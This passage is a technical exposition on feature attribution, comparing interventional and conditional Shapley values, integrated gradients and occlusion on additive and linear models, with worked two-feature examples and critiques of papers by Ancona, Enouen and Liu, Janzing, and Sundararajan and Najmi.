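Ancona and colleagues (2017) try to prove a converse, that the methods agree only on linear models. They use a property called Sensitivity-n, which a method has if the attributions of any n features add up to the drop in output when those features are all reset to zero together. Occlusion has Sensitivity-1 by definition, and when n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as efficiency.

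Their Proposition 4 covers five methods: occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient times input, and two techniques that pass credit backwards through a network's layers, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. According to the proposition, all five satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they are equivalent.

The "if" half is correct for a zero baseline. The proof of the "only if" half assumes that every non-linear model has two features whose joint removal changes the output by something other than the sum of their separate effects. The non-linear model x₁² + x₂² is a counterexample, because removing both features lowers the output by x₁² + x₂², which is the sum of the separate drops. This step of the proof requires the model to be non-additive, which is a stronger condition than being non-linear.

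The proposition is also false for |x₁| + |x₂|, which a small neural network can compute exactly with units that output max(0, z). This model is not linear on inputs of both signs, yet all five methods give |x₁| and |x₂| and satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. The five include gradient times input, which fails on x₁² + x₂² because it gives twice the right amounts.

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, claim only one direction of the equivalence, that occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produce exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. They add that the methods differ on non-linear models, but they overlook non-linear models that are additive.

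Conversely, if the occlusion values add up to f(x) − f(x′) at every input x, the model is additive. The proof starts with inputs that differ from the baseline x′ in only two features. Occlusion counts the pure interaction of those two features twice, so the values can add up to f(x) − f(x′) only if that interaction is zero. Once all pairwise interactions are ruled out, the same argument on inputs that differ from the baseline in three features rules out three-way interactions, and so on. Baseline Shapley values always add up to f(x) − f(x′), as do integrated gradients on smooth models, so occlusion can match either method at every input only if the model is additive.

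Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients can agree at every input even when the model is not additive. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Sarpong and Commey show that both give (½, ½). Feng and colleagues prove that the two methods agree on any product of distinct features, for every input and baseline, so comparing them never reveals such an interaction. In the example above, occlusion gives (1, 1), which does reveal it. But with the baseline at (1, 0), all three methods give (0, 1), because only the second feature changes.

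Even when every feature differs from its baseline, all three methods can agree at a single input by coincidence. Consider

f = 3x₁x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₃

with a zero baseline and input (1, 1, 1). Baseline Shapley, integrated gradients and occlusion each give every feature −1, and these add up to the output of −3. But the model consists entirely of interactions, which happen to offset one another at this input. At (1, 1, 0), occlusion gives the first two features −2 each, while the other methods give them −1 each. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) warns that agreement between two methods cannot by itself show that either is faithful to the model, and this example extends the warning to three.

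### Networks that are almost additive

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues trained a small network that behaved almost linearly. It classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using the 5,000 most frequent words and a single hidden layer of 250 units. To test Sensitivity-n, they removed random groups of words and measured the correlation between the sum of their attributions and the drop in output. All the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every group size. They concluded that each word contributed to the output independently of its context.

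Correlation ignores scale, so a method whose attributions were all twice as large as they should be would still have passed this test. A recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence and can multiply signals together, reached the same 87.3% accuracy on the reviews. The interactions between signals did not improve accuracy, but they did affect the explanations, and DeepLIFT no longer tracked integrated gradients.

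Fumagalli and colleagues examined a later language model, also trained on IMDB reviews, and found clear interactions. They gave it the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Adding "but" to an empty sentence lowered the score, while adding it after all the other words raised the score, and its Shapley value was positive. Its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" were strongly positive, which makes sense for a word that reverses the direction of a sentence. An additive model could not produce these results, because the contribution of "but" would have to be the same in every context.

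A model fitted to data with an additive relationship is not necessarily additive. Feng and colleagues generated 10,000 examples from a sum of five one-feature curves plus noise, and fitted neural networks to them. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients are identical for the true function, but they differed slightly for the fitted networks because the networks had learned small interactions that the true function lacks. Feng and colleagues judged that the differences were not substantial.

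Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the attributions for models that are close to linear. If a smooth model's features lie between 0 and 1 and the attribution method satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, the attributions differ from slope times deviation from baseline by at most a constant times the model's maximum curvature.

The proof also requires that small changes in the model's output cause only small changes in the attributions. Integrated gradients doesn't meet this requirement, because a tiny ripple in the output can still be very steep. One can prove a similar bound for integrated gradients directly, because limited curvature keeps the slope from changing much along the line from the baseline to the input.

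### Recovering the curves of an additive model

Fumagalli and colleagues' Theorem 2 sets out when the choice of value function makes no difference. It has three parts:

- If the model is linear, the interventional function gives the same results as the baseline function with the mean input as baseline, under any dependence.
- If the features are independent, the conditional and interventional functions coincide for every model.
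- If the features are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, all three functions coincide, again with the mean as baseline.

Multilinear models can include products such as x₁x₂, for which independence is essential. Suppose both features are standard normal and the input is (1, 1). If the features are independent, the interventional values are (½, ½), the same as with a baseline of (0, 0). If their correlation is 0.5, the average output rises from 0 to 0.5 and the interventional values fall to (¼, ¼).

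The second part of the theorem covers additive models with nonlinear terms when the features are independent, though it does not name them. Their conditional and interventional values therefore agree, but values computed with the mean baseline can differ, as they did for x².

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that interventional Shapley values recover the curves of any additive model, however strongly the features depend on one another. Plotting a feature's attributions against its values gives gᵢ, shifted so that its average is zero. For conditional Shapley values, their proof requires independent features, and they show that the result can fail when features are dependent.

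Bordt and von Luxburg checked this with an additive model trained on US census data about travel to work. They ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings and plotted the attributions of a feature that encodes the area where a person works. The attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve for this feature, which is a step function. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that Shapley values do not depend on the gradient at the input. For example, an applicant who earns 100 gets 40 points from the capped income term, although its slope there is zero.

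The plots also help detect interactions. In a model with interactions, two people with the same value of a feature can get different attributions for it, so the points scatter around the curve. Bordt and von Luxburg show such scatter for the age feature of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. Conversely, if every feature's points lie on a single curve, the model is additive on those inputs, because efficiency makes the prediction equal to a constant plus the sum of the curves.

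A single explanation is not enough for this test. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that many different models give the same Shapley values at a given input, and that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when it takes part in several interactions of opposite sign.

Additive models are also common enough in practice for these results to matter. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model with boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four datasets. The additive model was competitive on all four, although at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets.

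## How correlation separates interventional from conditional Shapley values

The conditional Shapley values of an additive model depend on how its features are related, even when the model is linear, but its interventional Shapley values do not. In the recurring example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 2), a correlation of 0.5 leaves the interventional attributions at (3, 2) but changes the conditional ones to (1.75, 3.25). Both pairs sum to 5, but feature 2 has the larger conditional attribution even though its weight is a third of feature 1's.

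### The formula for two features

For a linear model, the conditional value function v(S) is the model's output when each feature outside S is replaced by its mean given the features in S, as Aas and colleagues point out. If those means are known, computing v(S) doesn't require simulating values for the missing features.

Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal with correlation ρ. The mean of X₂ given X₁ = x₁ is then ρx₁, and the mean of X₁ given X₂ = x₂ is ρx₂. Leaving out the constant b, which cancels, we get

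v(∅) = 0

v({1}) = w₁x₁ + ρw₂x₁

v({2}) = w₂x₂ + ρw₁x₂

v({1, 2}) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Feature 1 adds w₁x₁ + ρw₂x₁ if it joins first and w₁x₁ − ρw₁x₂ if it joins last. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, and the same steps give the value for feature 2:

φ₁ = w₁x₁ + ½ρ(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

φ₂ = w₂x₂ − ½ρ(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

The corrections are equal and opposite, so the Shapley values have the same sum at every correlation. In the example, the correction to feature 1 is ½ × 0.5 × (1 × 1 − 3 × 2) = −1.25.

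*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the same formula for any two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The derivation also requires each feature's conditional mean to be linear in the other feature, as it is for normal features. For other means and variances, x becomes the deviation from the mean, and ρ becomes the slope of the line that predicts one feature from the other.

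### Why credit moves between features

The correction terms have a fairly simple meaning, although Rozenfeld finds them difficult to interpret. The part of feature 2's term that one would predict from x₁ is ρw₂x₁, and half of it goes to feature 1. Likewise, half of ρw₁x₂, the part of feature 1's term that one would predict from x₂, goes to feature 2.

In the example, x₂ = 2 predicts x₁ = 1, which is the actual value of x₁. All 3 points of feature 1's term are therefore predictable from feature 2, which receives half of them, 1.5. Similarly, x₁ = 1 predicts x₂ = 0.5, which is worth 0.5 points, and feature 1 receives half of that, 0.25. Feature 1's total is 3 − 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.

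At the input (1, 2), the conditional attributions are 3 − 2.5ρ and 2 + 2.5ρ, so feature 2 has the larger attribution when the correlation exceeds 0.2. If the correlation is below −0.8, feature 2's attribution is negative, even though its weight is positive and its value is above average. As the correlation approaches 1, the attributions approach 0.5 and 4.5, but this input becomes very unusual because the two features are nearly always almost equal. At a more typical input, where both features are close to x, each gets about ½(w₁ + w₂)x, whatever the individual weights.

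Features need not be normally distributed for correlation to shift attribution between them in this way. In the lender's model, 500 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments, both interventional attributions were −20 for the applicant who earns 50 and has missed one payment. Suppose that people who earn 50 have missed 0.6 payments on average, against 0.5 for all applicants, and that people who have missed one payment earn 55 on average, against 60 for all applicants. The conditional values are then v(∅) = 600, v({income}) = 576, v({missed payments}) = 570 and v(both) = 560, so income gets −17 and missed payments get −23.

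A feature with zero weight can also receive credit. If w₁ = 0, the formula gives φ₁ = ½ρw₂x₁. Rozenfeld considers this the main problem with the formula. For the model 3x₁ at the input (1, 2) with ρ = 0.5, feature 1 and the unused feature 2 each get 1.5. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) speeds up the calculation of interventional values for models built from many decision trees by skipping, for each feature, the trees that never use it. This shortcut fails for conditional values, because a feature can receive credit from a tree that does not contain it.

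The correction averages to zero across inputs, but it still affects global importance, measured by mean absolute attribution. In the recurring example, feature 2's score is 0.80 for the interventional version and 1.31 for the conditional one, an increase of almost two thirds. Feature 1's score hardly changes, going from 2.39 to 2.35.

Even weak correlation can matter. Aas and colleagues fitted a linear model to data generated from x₁ + x₂ + x₃ plus noise, with equally correlated normal features, and measured each method's error against the exact conditional Shapley values. Once the correlation exceeded 0.05, Kernel SHAP, which estimates interventional values, was less accurate than every method that modelled the dependence. Its error includes the difference between interventional and conditional values, which more data would not remove.

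### An interaction that the model does not have

In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount whenever it joins under the interventional function, but under the conditional function the amount depends on the order. Feature 1 adds 3.5 if it joins first, because x₁ = 1 also raises the expected value of x₂. It adds nothing if it joins last, because the expected value of x₁ given x₂ = 2 is already 1. Feature 2 adds 5 if it joins first and 1.5 if it joins last.

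This dependence on order means that the value function contains an interaction. For two standard normal features, the pure interaction is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = −ρ(w₂x₁ + w₁x₂)

which is 5 − 3.5 − 5 + 0 = −3.5 in the example. The model only adds up its inputs, so the interaction comes entirely from the data. Its negative sign reflects double counting, since the separate contributions of 3.5 and 5 both include the information that the features share.

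Fumagalli and colleagues list general formulas for two normal features that confirm these numbers. Their conditional main effect, the amount that a feature adds when it joins first, is

wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) + wⱼ(σᵢⱼ/σᵢ²)(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of feature i, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two features. This gives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 for feature 1 and 2 + 3 = 5 for feature 2. Their interaction is minus the sum of the two added terms, −(0.5 + 3) = −3.5. The Shapley value splits an interaction equally, so the attributions are 3.5 − 1.75 = 1.75 and 5 − 1.75 = 3.25, as before.

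Written as functions of the input, the conditional main effects are 3.5x₁ and 2.5x₂, and the whole decomposition is

3x₁ + x₂ = 3.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − (0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂)

The term in brackets counts as an interaction even though it is a sum of one-feature terms. The same happens in any additive model with two features, because its pure interaction consists of a function of x₁ that predicts g₂ and a function of x₂ that predicts g₁.

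Correlation also changes how to read plots of attributions against feature values. Bordt and von Luxburg showed that for interventional values of an additive model, the points lie exactly on the model's curve for that feature. The conditional attribution of feature 1 is 3.25x₁ − 0.75x₂, so it varies with x₂ even when x₁ is fixed. Among inputs with x₁ = 1, it averages 2.875 with a standard deviation of 0.65. This scatter is not a sign that the model multiplies features together.

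### Which methods still agree

When the features are correlated, interventional Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion all still give (3, 2) if the baseline is the mean input. Conditional Shapley values then differ from these, and also from the conditional version of occlusion, which leaves out one feature and predicts it from the others.

| Contribution | Interventional | Conditional |
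|---|---|---|
| Joining first | (3, 2) | (3.5, 5) |
| Shapley average | (3, 2) | (1.75, 3.25) |
| Joining last | (3, 2) | (0, 1.5) |

The conditional contributions on joining first sum to 8.5 and those on joining last sum to 1.5. Only the Shapley average sums to 5.

With more features, a feature's conditional contribution can vary widely depending on when it joins. Fumagalli and colleagues explained the input (1, 1, 1, 1) for a model fitted to 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. There were four standard normal features, but the function does not use x₄. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, each of the four had a conditional contribution that was about equally high if it joined first and small if it joined last.

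The linear part of this function, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, alone shows why. At the same input and correlation, each used feature adds 5.6 if it joins first, and the unused one adds 5.4, because each feature strongly predicts the others. A used feature adds only 0.07 if it joins last, and the unused one adds nothing. The conditional Shapley values are about 1.53 for each used feature and 1.41 for the unused one, whereas the interventional values are 2 and 0.

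If the features of an additive model fall into groups that are independent of one another, interventional and conditional Shapley values give each group the same total, even when they differ on individual features. This is because correlation moves credit only between features in the same group. The equal totals are one argument for the proposal by Aas and colleagues to cluster dependent features and report the sum of the Shapley values in each cluster.

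The formula extends to any number of normal features. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) derives a closed form for features that fall into equally correlated blocks, and *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) gives one for any pattern of correlation. Each attribution is still a weighted sum of deviations from the mean, but the sum can include every feature's deviation. In practice the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, one has to estimate the value of each set of known features.

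### When the two versions coincide

For an additive model, the difference between the two value functions is

v_cond(S) − v_int(S) = Σ ( E[gⱼ(Xⱼ) | X_S = x_S] − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)] ), summed over j not in S

The value functions coincide for every set and every input exactly when each term in this sum is zero:

E[gⱼ(Xⱼ) | X_S] = E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)] for every S and every j not in S

In words, knowing some features must never change the expected contribution of another. If this holds, the difference is zero. The condition is also necessary, because when S contains every feature except j, the sum has only one term, which must then be zero. The condition for smaller sets follows, because the mean contribution of j given a few features is an average of its means given all the other features. With n features, it is therefore enough to check n conditions, one for each feature given all the rest.

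Interventional and conditional Shapley values can differ even when features are uncorrelated. Let X₁ be standard normal and let X₂ = X₁² − 1. The correlation is zero because large values of X₂ occur equally often with positive and negative values of X₁, but X₁ determines X₂. For the model f = x₂ at the input (2, 3), the interventional attributions are (0, 3). Under the conditional function, knowing either feature gives the full output of 3, so the attributions are (1.5, 1.5). Rozenfeld writes that the two versions agree when features are uncorrelated, which is true for normal features but not in general.

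Whether the condition holds depends on the model as well as the data. For the earlier coin-toss features, X₁ and X₂ = ±X₁, interventional and conditional Shapley values agree for every linear model. But they disagree for f = x₂², because X₁ determines X₂².

If two normal features are correlated, no term that varies satisfies the condition, although the effect can be weaker for curved terms. For an additive model with two features, the general formula is

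φ₁ = g₁(x₁) − E[g₁(X₁)] + ½[m₂(x₁) − m₁(x₂)]

Here m₂(x₁) is the amount by which knowing x₁ changes the expected value of g₂(X₂), and m₁(x₂) is the corresponding change in the expected value of g₁(X₁). For f = x₂² with standard normal features, m₂(x₁) = ρ²(x₁² − 1). If ρ = 0.5, then ρ² = 0.25, and at the input (2, 2) the interventional attributions are (0, 3) and the conditional ones are (0.375, 2.625).

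Interventional and conditional Shapley values can also be equal when their value functions differ. For a linear model with two standard normal features, the correction disappears at inputs where w₂x₁ = w₁x₂. This happens at the input (3, 1) in the recurring example, where both versions give (9, 1). Under the conditional value function, feature 1 adds 10.5 if it joins first and 7.5 if it joins last, but these average to 9 because 1.5 of credit moves in each direction. If two features are exact copies and have equal weights, the attributions agree at every input that can occur. Agreement on a few predictions is therefore weak evidence that dependence does not matter.

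### Redundant and synergistic interactions

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, study these interactions for models in general. They call an interaction redundant if the covariance between the pure interaction and the model's output across the data is negative, and synergistic if it is positive.

The interaction in the recurring example is redundant. The output has a variance of 13. Feature 1 alone would explain 12.25 of it and feature 2 alone 6.25, which add up to 5.5 more than the output's variance. The interaction, −(0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂), has a covariance of −5.5 with the output, which removes the excess.

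Dependence between features and products in the model can each create either redundancy or synergy. Enouen and Liu's two illustrations show only dependence creating redundancy and a product creating synergy. An additive model can represent the redundant example exactly, while the synergistic one needs a term that combines two features.

An additive model can have a synergistic interaction. If the correlation in the recurring example is −0.3 instead of 0.5, the output's variance is 8.2, of which feature 1 alone explains 7.29 and feature 2 alone only 0.01. The remaining 0.9 is the interaction's covariance with the output, and the interaction is synergistic because this covariance is positive. When only one feature is known, a high value suggests a low value of the other, which offsets part of the known feature's effect. At the input (1, 2), the features are worth 2.7 and 0.2 separately but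 5 together.

For the model x + xy, where x and y are standard normal features with correlation ρ, Enouen and Liu find a covariance of 1 − 4ρ². When |ρ| > 0.5, their definition classifies the interaction as redundant, even though the model contains a product. They conclude that covariance is not enough to separate the two types of interaction in general, and that separating them requires comparing how well additive models with different sets of terms can fit the output.

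### Additive models and interaction-free models

Enouen and Liu distinguish two classes of model. GAM-1, named after "generalised additive model", contains all additive models, and ANOVA-1 contains the models whose conditional decomposition has no interactions. ANOVA-1 is a strict subset of GAM-1 when features are correlated (their Theorem 3).

If all the interactions are zero, the model is additive, because the parts of the decomposition add up to the model and only a constant and one-feature terms remain. The converse is false, since the recurring example is additive but has an interaction of −3.5. A simpler counterexample is the model f = x₂ with a correlated feature x₁ that the model does not use. Its interaction is −(E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁] − E[X₂]), which cannot be zero everywhere if the two features are correlated.

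Unless the features obey an exact relationship, such as one being a copy of another, ANOVA-1 consists of the additive models whose interventional and conditional value functions are the same. ANOVA-1 therefore contains every additive model when all the features are independent, but any dependence excludes some additive models, even if the features are uncorrelated. If Xⱼ depends on the other features, their values change the probability that Xⱼ falls in some range, and a model that outputs 1 in that range and 0 elsewhere is additive but not in ANOVA-1.

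Enouen and Liu's Theorem 1 states that SHAP (their term for conditional Shapley values) can be used to answer every question about the models in a class if and only if none of those models has an interaction in its conditional decomposition. Their test is to vary one feature at a time, record how its attribution changes, and treat the sum of the resulting curves as the model. Theorems 2 and 4 extend these results to methods and models that allow interactions among up to k features.

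This reconstruction gives 3.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 1.75 for the recurring example at (1, 2). It is correct at that point, but its slopes are wrong, and at (0, 0) it gives −1.75 instead of 0. The same procedure with interventional values recovers 3x₁ + x₂ exactly.

However, the "only if" half of Theorem 1 is too strong as stated. The slopes equal w₁ + 0.25w₂ and w₂ + 0.25w₁, so someone who knows that the model is linear and that the correlation is 0.5 can solve for the true weights, 3 and 1. The attributions do contain the information here, but recovering it requires knowing how the features depend on each other.

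### Using an additive model to check SHAP

Based on these theorems, Enouen and Liu suggest a practical test: training an additive model on the same data as the black box, the more complex model that needs explaining. They say that SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on that dataset if the additive model easily matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, and that users should be wary if it cannot.

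A failed test is informative because a model that is not additive must have interactions. On a dataset of bird photographs with 200 species, Enouen and Liu's neural network identified 65.0% of the birds correctly, while a version that added up separate scores for small patches of the image identified 33.2%. They acknowledge that a better-trained additive model might narrow this gap, but it would have to gain 31.8 percentage points to close it.

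Passing the test shows much less, because the inclusion in Theorem 3 is strict. Theorem 1 requires a model without conditional interactions, whereas the test can only show that an additive model is good enough. The recurring example is its own additive match, so it passes perfectly. Yet its conditional Shapley values reverse the ranking of the features at (1, 2) and give the wrong slopes when read as curves. For conditional values, passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient unless the features are independent.

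The same distinction affects how Enouen and Liu interpret one of their experiments. They predicted which of seven tree types covers a plot of land, using features such as altitude and soil. An additive model reached 72.4% accuracy, a neural network 80.4%, and an additive model with some interaction terms 82.2%. They present this dataset as strong evidence of a redundant interaction, because altitude and soil are correlated and predict similar things. But an additive model can represent this kind of redundancy without loss. The eight-point gap between the additive model and the neural network suggests that the features also combine non-additively.

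The bike-rental data suited the test better. The additive model had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, compared with 6.59% for a neural network and 6.23% for an additive model with interaction terms. An additive model without interaction terms cannot represent the important interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day, which arises because people keep different schedules at weekends.

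One could fix the test by also trying to predict each term of the fitted additive model, gⱼ(Xⱼ), from the other features. If no term can be predicted, the coincidence condition holds and the conditional values follow the model's curves. In the recurring example, each feature explains a quarter of the variance of the other's term, so the model fails this second step.

For interventional values, the second step is unnecessary if the black box is additive. But when features are strongly dependent, an additive model can match the black box's predictions on the data even if the black box is not additive. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are standard normal and always equal, and the black box computes x₁x₂. The additive model x₁² makes identical predictions on every input that occurs. At (2, 2), the conditional attributions are (1.5, 1.5) for both models, because they depend only on predictions for inputs that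 can occur. The interventional attributions are (1.5, 1.5) for the black box and (3, 0) for the additive model.

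## The case for interventional Shapley values

Supporters of interventional Shapley values want to explain the function a model computes. Features may be correlated in the world, but a user can feed the model any combination of values and observe the output. If an attribution measures how a linear model's output responds to an input, correlations between features should not change it.

### Inputs and the quantities they record

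Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put this view in causal terms. They distinguish an object's true features from the algorithm's inputs. For example, an applicant's actual income is a true feature, and the number entered in the model's income field is an input. The two normally match, but someone can enter a different number without changing the applicant's actual income or the model's input for missed payments.

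The inputs cause the output, because the program computes the output from them. To leave some features out, we set the known inputs to their values by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. Setting some inputs has no effect on the rest, which keep their ordinary joint distribution. If Y is the model's output, then

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

and the right-hand side is the interventional value function. Some of the resulting inputs may be impossible in reality, which critics count against the method, but the model still returns an output for them.

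The conditional value function instead gives the expected output after observing X_S = x_S. Janzing and colleagues consider features that share a hidden common cause. A high value of one feature is then evidence about the others, so the expected output changes partly because of their influence. In the recurring example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.5, setting x₁ to 1 gives an average output of 3, while observing x₁ = 1 gives 3.5 because the expected value of x₂ rises from 0 to 0.5.

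This argument requires very little causal knowledge. It uses only the causal relation between the model's inputs and its output, so it doesn't matter whether low income causes missed payments or illness causes both. But interventional values do not predict how a real raise would change an applicant's score, because the raise might also affect missed payments, and these values ignore that effect.

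For a linear model, one can check an interventional attribution by experiment. The applicant who earns 50 and has missed one payment gets −20 for income, and changing the income to the average of 60 raises the score by 20 points. The conditional attribution for income, −17 in the earlier example, does not match this change.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, is the right quantity. They wrote their paper partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, and they cite Aas and colleagues as an example of such an attempt.

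They also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated normal features and smartphone sensor data. In the sensor experiment, they repeatedly picked four of 561 variables at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared its Shapley values with wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). They concluded that the interventional version was the better choice. But this test is circular, because the formula they treated as correct is the one for interventional Shapley values. The experiments show how much the two versions differ, but the case for preferring one has to rest on the causal argument.

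### Changing inputs to audit a model

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, had already used interventions to measure influence. They imagine a moving company that hires staff using a classifier whose inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The classifier approves 20% of women. An analyst finds that replacing each woman's gender with a random value leaves the number of approvals unchanged, while replacing her lifting ability raises it. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences these decisions more than gender does. This matters legally because the company might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

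Their Shapley values for individual decisions are interventional. They replace a set of features with values from its joint distribution, drawn without regard to the features that stay fixed. (Sundararajan and Najmi describe the method as drawing each feature separately, but that is not how Datta and colleagues define it for sets.)

Datta and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on census data, to predict income, and on a survey of young people, to predict arrests. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without. These are the results for logistic regression:

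| Measure for gender | Income, with | Income, without | Arrests, with | Arrests, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the prediction | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Influence when randomised | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definition of influence, so they are less informative than the correlations, which barely changed. An auditor therefore could not tell from a measure of association whether the classifier used gender. The experiment did not include conditional Shapley values, but they also depend on association and would generally not be zero for the classifiers without gender.

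Even when the interventional value for sex is zero, the classifier's predictions can differ between men and women because other features are correlated with sex. Datta and colleagues address this by measuring how much randomising each input changes the gap between the groups' outcomes. In one income classifier, marital status had more influence on this gap than sex itself. An interventional method can therefore trace a disparity to the inputs that produce it, without crediting a feature that the model ignores.

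### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The best-known objection to conditional Shapley values is that they violate the dummy axiom. Take the model f = x₁ with a second feature that it does not use. If both are standard normal with correlation ρ, the earlier two-feature formula gives the conditional values

φ₁ = x₁ − ½ρx₂

φ₂ = ½ρx₂

At the input (0.5, 2) with ρ = 0.5, the conditional Shapley values assign the whole 0.5 to x₂, which the model does not use, and nothing to x₁, which it does. At (0, 2), x₁ and the output both equal their means, yet the conditional values are −0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The interventional values are (0.5, 0) at the first input and (0, 0) at the second.

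Janzing and colleagues use the same model with two binary features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. The ignored feature then gets an attribution of x₁/2 − ¼, which is half of the output's deviation from its average. This is ¼ when both features are 1 and −¼ when both are 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi found such credit in a model fitted to real data. They used the Lasso, a regression method that can set weights to exactly zero, to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. Only three of the ten features had non-zero weights: body mass index (399), blood pressure (4.9) and one blood measurement (291). The other seven, including age and sex, had zero weight. When they explained the predictions for 20 patients, the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the zero-weight features, while baseline Shapley gave them zero.

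The sizes of these attributions are less informative because they depend heavily on how one estimates conditional expectations from sparse data. But even if we knew the conditional distribution exactly, by the formula above, a feature the model ignores would still get credit when it is correlated with one the model uses.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a fairness auditor who sees a non-zero attribution to sex could think that a model uses sex when the rules forbid it and the model does not. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* notes that US lenders must tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. A lender that relied on conditional values could likewise name a factor that its model never used.

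Interventional values avoid both mistakes. In a linear model, a feature that varies gets an interventional attribution of zero at every input if and only if its weight is zero.

Global importance scores can have the same problem. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that one Shapley-based score of predictive power can assign importance to irrelevant features correlated with relevant ones.

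### Attributions that fall when the feature rises

Conditional values can also move in the wrong direction. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model f = 100x + y and a dataset in which the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. The output rises with y, but the conditional attribution of y falls:

| Input (x, y) | Output | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | (16.6, 16.1) | (33.3, −0.7) |
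| (1, 1) | 101 | (41.6, −7.9) | (33.3, 0.3) |

In this dataset, y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so observing y = 0 implies that the output includes the 100 points from x, and y gets part of the credit. Observing y = 1 lowers the expected output from 67.3 to 51, because x is then more likely to be 0. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that these attributions could lead a reader to think that raising y lowers the output.

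The same thing can happen in a linear model with two standard normal features, where raising x₂ by 1 changes its conditional attribution by w₂ + ½ρw₁. With w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 1, this change is negative for any correlation below −0.02. In the recurring example, the correlation would have to be below −2/3. The problem arises most easily when a feature with a small weight is negatively correlated with one that has a large weight. Sundararajan and Najmi saw no significant failures of this kind in their diabetes study. For a linear model, the interventional attribution always changes by w₂, so it cannot fail in this way.

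Another of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections applies to the interventional version too. Take f = x + y, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. At the input (2, 2), x gets 1 − p and y gets 1 − q, where p and q are the probabilities that x and y, respectively, are 2. They call this a failure of symmetry, because the features have equal values and the model treats them alike. They prefer baseline Shapley.

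Janzing and colleagues accept the unequal attributions because the value farther from its mean contributes more to the output's deviation from average. This seems right if the aim is to explain why a prediction differs from the average. Someone who wants equal attributions can use a baseline with equal values for the two features.

### Do conditional values fail linearity?

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional Shapley values are not linear in the model. As explained earlier, this is false for a fixed set of features with a fixed distribution. In their counterexample, they explain the models x and y² with one feature each but explain the sum x + y² with both features, so y seems to get 22.5 from the separate models and only 13.25 from the sum.

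They also report large failures of linearity for an ensemble of two small decision trees. Such failures cannot occur if every calculation uses the same features and the same conditional distribution, so the features or the distribution must have changed between calculations.

The counterexample does expose a real weakness, which is that conditional attributions depend on which features one includes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* analyses what happens when a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature. Suppose we add a copy of x₂ to the recurring example and the model ignores it. At the input (1, 2), the attributions are:

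| Features included | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | (1.75, 3.25) | (3, 2) |
| x₁, x₂, copy of x₂ | (1.17, 1.92, 1.92) | (3, 2, 0) |

Feature 1 adds 3.5 to the expected output if it joins before x₂ and its copy, and nothing if it joins after either of them. Adding the copy reduces the share of orders in which feature 1 joins first from a half to a third, so its attribution falls from 1.75 to 1.17. With nine copies it would fall to 0.32, although the model and its predictions would be the same.

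Two auditors could therefore get different explanations of the same function because only one included a redundant column. Treating identical columns as a single player would restore the original values, but when columns are only similar, someone has to decide which ones to merge.

### Information and use

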